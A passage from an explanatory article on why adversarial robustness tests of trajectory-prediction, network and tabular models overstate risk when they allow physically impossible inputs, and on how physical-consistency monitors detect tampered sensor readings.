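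Strange results are worth checking because a screening test may reject the most original designs. The check in the screening example wrongly rejected only 45 sound designs (5%), but if it mostly rejects unfamiliar designs, those 45 may include the most original ones. The stories of strange results that proved right do not show how often this happens, since people retell the successes. The swimmers in Sims's simulator looked just as inventive, but they depended on energy that the simulator wrongly supplied.

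### Robustness tests with impossible inputs

Physical possibility also matters when researchers test how badly a model can fail. In an adversarial test, they search for small changes to an input that make the model give a wrong answer, usually within a mathematical limit such as a maximum change to each number. The inputs within that limit form a feasible set, which can differ from the set of inputs that could occur in reality. The test overstates the risk if the feasible set contains impossible inputs, and can understate it if the set leaves out possible ones.

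A test with a single limit can accept impossible motions and also reject possible ones. Suppose a self-driving car records another car's position every 0.1 s, and a test allows each position to move by up to 0.9 m. Moving one position by just 0.1 m changes the acceleration computed at that point by 2 × 0.1/0.1² = 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity, so the test accepts motions that no ordinary car could make. It also rejects ordinary hard braking, because a driver who brakes at 5 m/s² for 1.2 s ends up ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 m behind where the car would have been at a steady speed.

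*Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this matters, using 1,024 left turns by 16 people in a driving simulator and a well-known prediction model, Trajectron++. The table gives the average error in the predicted positions over the next 1.2 s, in tests designed to maximise that error.

| Changes allowed | Prediction error | Average acceleration of the altered car |
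|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| Past positions within 0.9 m | 4.05 m | 53 m/s² |
| The same, with limits on motion taken from the data | 3.07 m | 49 m/s² |
| Only past motion that a car could follow | 1.03 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| The same, with a realistic future as well | 0.25 m | 0.9 m/s² |

In the tests that altered positions directly, the average curvature corresponded to a turning radius of about 5 cm. Most of the apparent weakness came from inputs that a car could not produce. The last row is lower than the one before it because an altered past can make the original turn impossible. A correct prediction of what the car would do next is then counted as an error because it doesn't match that turn.

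In the realistic tests, the researchers also searched for collisions that the model would miss. Over 70% of the altered cars were on a collision course while the model predicted a safe path. The model's average error did not reveal this danger, because it was about 0.12 m, the same as for unaltered cars. The study covers one model and one manoeuvre, and the researchers had full access to the model, so the percentage is not an estimate of risk on the road.

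An earlier study, *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022), found larger effects. It kept speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration within three standard deviations of each dataset's average, but prediction errors still rose by about 150% across ten combinations of models and data.

Setting a separate limit on each quantity can permit impossible combinations. A speed of 1 m/s and a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s² are each ordinary for a car, but together they would require a turning radius of 1²/3 ≈ 0.33 m, which is impossibly tight. Schumann and colleagues applied this method in the third row of their table, where it failed to keep the motion realistic. They believe it failed mainly because it limits the altered motion only in absolute terms, and not how far that motion departs from the original. Their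 data also included crashes, which widened the permitted range. Zhang and colleagues had checked by hand that the limits from their own data were reasonable, so this failure does not show that Zhang and colleagues' results depended on impossible motion.

Similar overstatement occurs outside physics. When *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) restricted altered network traffic to valid records, the measured severity fell by 52% to 99.8% for most types of test. *CaFA* (2025), which concerns models of tabular data, explains that a search over a model's numerical inputs often breaks rules that real records must obey. However, a review of such work, *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), warns that incomplete rules admit invalid inputs and badly specified ones can narrow the search too far.

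### Monitors based on physical relations

The same physical conditions can serve as a defence. Schumann and colleagues note that simple filters on acceleration and turning would easily detect the impossible tracks. Zhang and colleagues observed that their altered tracks changed acceleration unusually often, so they proposed detecting this pattern and smoothing the suspect tracks before prediction. Smoothing, together with random variations in the training data, reduced the prediction error under attack by 28%. However, a filter for impossible motion cannot detect a dangerous path that a real car could follow.

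In a factory or a water network, readings from different sensors must be consistent with one another. *ConAML* (2020) writes these constraints as linear equations and inequalities. It tests robustness only with altered readings that satisfy the constraints, because an operator or an automatic error check could notice readings that violate them.

For example, a pipe carrying 10 units splits into two, which carry 6 and 4. If the first outflow meter reads 7, the measured outflows add up to 11 and the monitor raises an alarm. Real meters are noisy, so the monitor needs a tolerance. If the three meters have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the imbalance is √3 × 0.1 ≈ 0.17. An alarm set at three standard deviations, or 0.52, rarely goes off by chance, but it misses most single-meter errors well below half a unit.

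The balance cannot reveal errors that cancel. If the true outflows are 6 and 4 but the meters read 7 and 3, the total is still 10. A second, separately wired meter on the first pipe would read 6 and expose the fault. Each independent measurement adds a relation that false readings have to satisfy, so adding sensors can help more than tightening the tolerance on the existing ones.

An alarm does not identify its cause. An imbalance of 1 could come from a faulty meter, tampering or a leak. *VLM-DEWM* has the same problem when a robot drops an object. Its monitor detects that the gripper is empty when it should be holding the object, but cannot determine whether the surface was too slippery or the grip too weak. The robot tries again, and may drop the object again unless its grip force changes.
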